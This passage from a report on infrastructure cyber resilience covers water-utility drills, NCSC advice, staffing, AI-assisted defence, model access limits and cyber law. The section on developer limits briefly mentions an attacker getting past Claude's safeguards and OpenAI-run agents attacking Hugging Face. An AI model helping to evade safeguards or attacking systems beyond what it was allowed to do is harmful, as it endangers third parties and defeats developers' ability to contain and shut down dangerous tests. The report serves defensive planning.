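A timed day of manual operation shows whether the instructions work. The utility should choose an ordinary weekday, warn the hospital and fire service, and keep somebody ready to restore automatic control. A supervisor then disconnects the remote links and asks the crew to run the pumps by hand. If the tower starts at 60% with the pump off, it will fall to 40% in 2 hours 30 minutes, so the crew has to start the pump before then. The supervisor records the arrival times, the highest and lowest water levels, and anything the crew could not find or operate.

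For part of the day, the crew should also work without mobile phones or help from suppliers, because both could fail in a real emergency. SecurityWeek reports that CISA wants operators to be able to sustain essential services in isolation for weeks or even months. A one-day test can't prove they could do that, but it shows how many people each shift needs. The manager can then draft a two-week rota to check whether there are enough staff to fill it.

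A restoration drill should use a spare controller or one that is out of service for maintenance. Someone who didn't write the instructions loads the program from the offline copy, using a laptop with no internet connection, then checks the setpoints and alarms. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* warns about recovery procedures that depend on a licensing server or the office network, and the drill will reveal these dependencies. The drill's duration also gives the utility a target for manual operation. If restoring one controller takes six hours and there are eight, a single employee working 12 hours a day needs four days, so the crew must be able to run the plant by hand for at least that long.

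For the outside check, the utility asks someone outside its network to look for its controllers, operator screens and remote logins. The tester needs the list of modems and phone accounts, and should only record what responds, without trying to log in. The check should run several times over a month, because a single scan can miss cellular links that drop out and return. The outside check also won't cover a private mobile network like the one the attackers used in Poland. For that, the utility has to ask the provider whether other customers' devices can reach its own, and then test the answer.

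The utility should also test its plan for disconnecting everything at once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that isolating one system at a time may not reveal every dependency. It recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan, since the crew may need it when the computers are down.

### The British advice and the problem of staff

In December 2026, the NCSC's Peter Haigh responded to the Zero Energy results with advice for all organisations, reported in Infosecurity Magazine. He said they should remove internet access from systems that don't need it, and take old systems offline if they can't properly scan, patch or monitor them. They should know who owns each connected system, fix flaws "within hours, not days", monitor continuously, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and practise their response. They also need to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems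 while keeping critical services running.

According to Help Net Security, owners should also assume that internet-facing systems of this kind may already be compromised until they replace or disconnect them. Haigh also thinks any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. He acknowledges that only the urgency is new, not the measures.

Most of this advice suits OT, but the advice to fix flaws within hours often doesn't, because owners first have to test the patch and plan an outage. They can still unplug a vulnerable controller's modem the same day, which removes the internet route to the flaw.

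John Watters, who heads the security company iCounter, objected to similar American advice in August. He told SC Media that a typical Midwestern water utility has "one IT person covering everything from email to the PLCs". In his view, such utilities need money, shared detection tools and regional help rather than another advisory. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, said it was unfair to leave small utilities to face automated attacks alone, and wanted more help containing intrusions and keeping services running.

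Both men work for companies that could profit from more spending, but they are right about the staffing. One person can't watch a network day and night, or test and install patches within hours on top of a normal job. The objection is weaker against disconnecting a modem or copying a control program, which take days and don't require a new department. Governments and local security workers can help with some of the work that needs more staff. Britain plans to spend £90 million on helping small and medium-sized businesses, including through access to NCSC services, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*. John Strand, who owns an American security firm, suggested that security workers offer their help to local utilities before a crisis.

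### How much AI helps defenders

Defenders can use AI to harden systems and improve detection, as the AI Security Institute and the NCSC propose in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. Some of the clearest numbers come from software repair. In August 2025, AI systems built by seven teams competed in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws.

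Those results are encouraging for software makers, and today's models are much stronger. But the results matter less to a waterworks, which can't rewrite the software in its PLCs and has to wait for the manufacturer's patch and then for a chance to install it. Finding flaws faster could leave owners with more known flaws than they have time to fix.

There is less evidence that AI can monitor industrial networks effectively. Britain has allocated £60 million to a national "Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents, but that funding is not evidence that the system works. A utility considering an AI monitoring product could run it alongside its existing checks for a month and stage a harmless unauthorised change. The trial would show whether the product detected the change, how many false alarms it raised, and whether anyone was available to respond.

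### Limits set by AI developers

AI developers can make attacks harder everywhere by restricting who may use a model's cyber capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level of its own safety rules, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. According to UNIAN, OpenAI says the public version of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has stricter limits than the version AISI tested and requires users to verify separately for cyber functions.

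This gives trusted defenders a head start and keeps casual attackers away from the strongest tools. But a determined user may get past the safeguards, as the Monterrey attacker did with Claude. And if open-weight models are four to six months behind, as Haigh estimates, any one model's restrictions protect owners for only a limited time. A utility could use that time to carry out the first four measures in its plan.

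Restrictions on customers also don't cover a developer's own experiments. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, so checking customers' identities would not have stopped the attack. Developers have to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and be able to shut them down. An infrastructure owner can't check whether they do.

### What the law requires

American law is much stricter about the main power grid than about water. NERC, which sets reliability rules for the North American grid, has mandatory cyber security standards that cover access controls, incident reporting and recovery plans. The requirements depend on how much harm losing a system could cause, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. The standards mostly leave out local distribution networks and very small generators, which is a gap if an attacker can switch many of them at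 once.

The US Environmental Protection Agency tried to bring water closer to that model. In March 2023, it told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states sued, joined by two water industry associations, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers and skipped the proper procedure. They also objected to the cost for small systems. A court suspended the rule in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. A 2018 law still requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cybersecurity risks. Braham, one of the Minnesota cities attacked this July, is too small to be covered.

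The European Union's NIS2 directive covers more sectors, including energy, transport, water, health and parts of the food industry. It requires organisations to manage risk, makes senior managers responsible for this, and requires a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, but many were late. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover, so many small waterworks fall outside it.

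Britain still relies on its 2018 Network and Information Systems Regulations. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' IT, with the same 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines. It wasn't yet law at the end of November 2026, and the House of Lords was due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the new duties would start in phases. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, doesn't expect them to have much effect until about 2028.

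Fast reporting can help the next victim, though it doesn't stop the first attack. Knowing about other attacks helped CERT Polska recognise the one on the smaller Polish heat plant. The British government also wants to learn from near misses involving AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Some members of the Lords want to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Birt considers the Bill too narrow because it covers only 12 infrastructure sectors, and that he has proposed a single regulator, an idea the government rejects.

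The government also plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Cabinet Office expects the ban to make these organisations less attractive to criminals, though it wouldn't deter a state that wants to cause damage. A hospital or waterworks barred from paying would depend on its own backups, so it should hold its first restoration drill before the ban takes effect.
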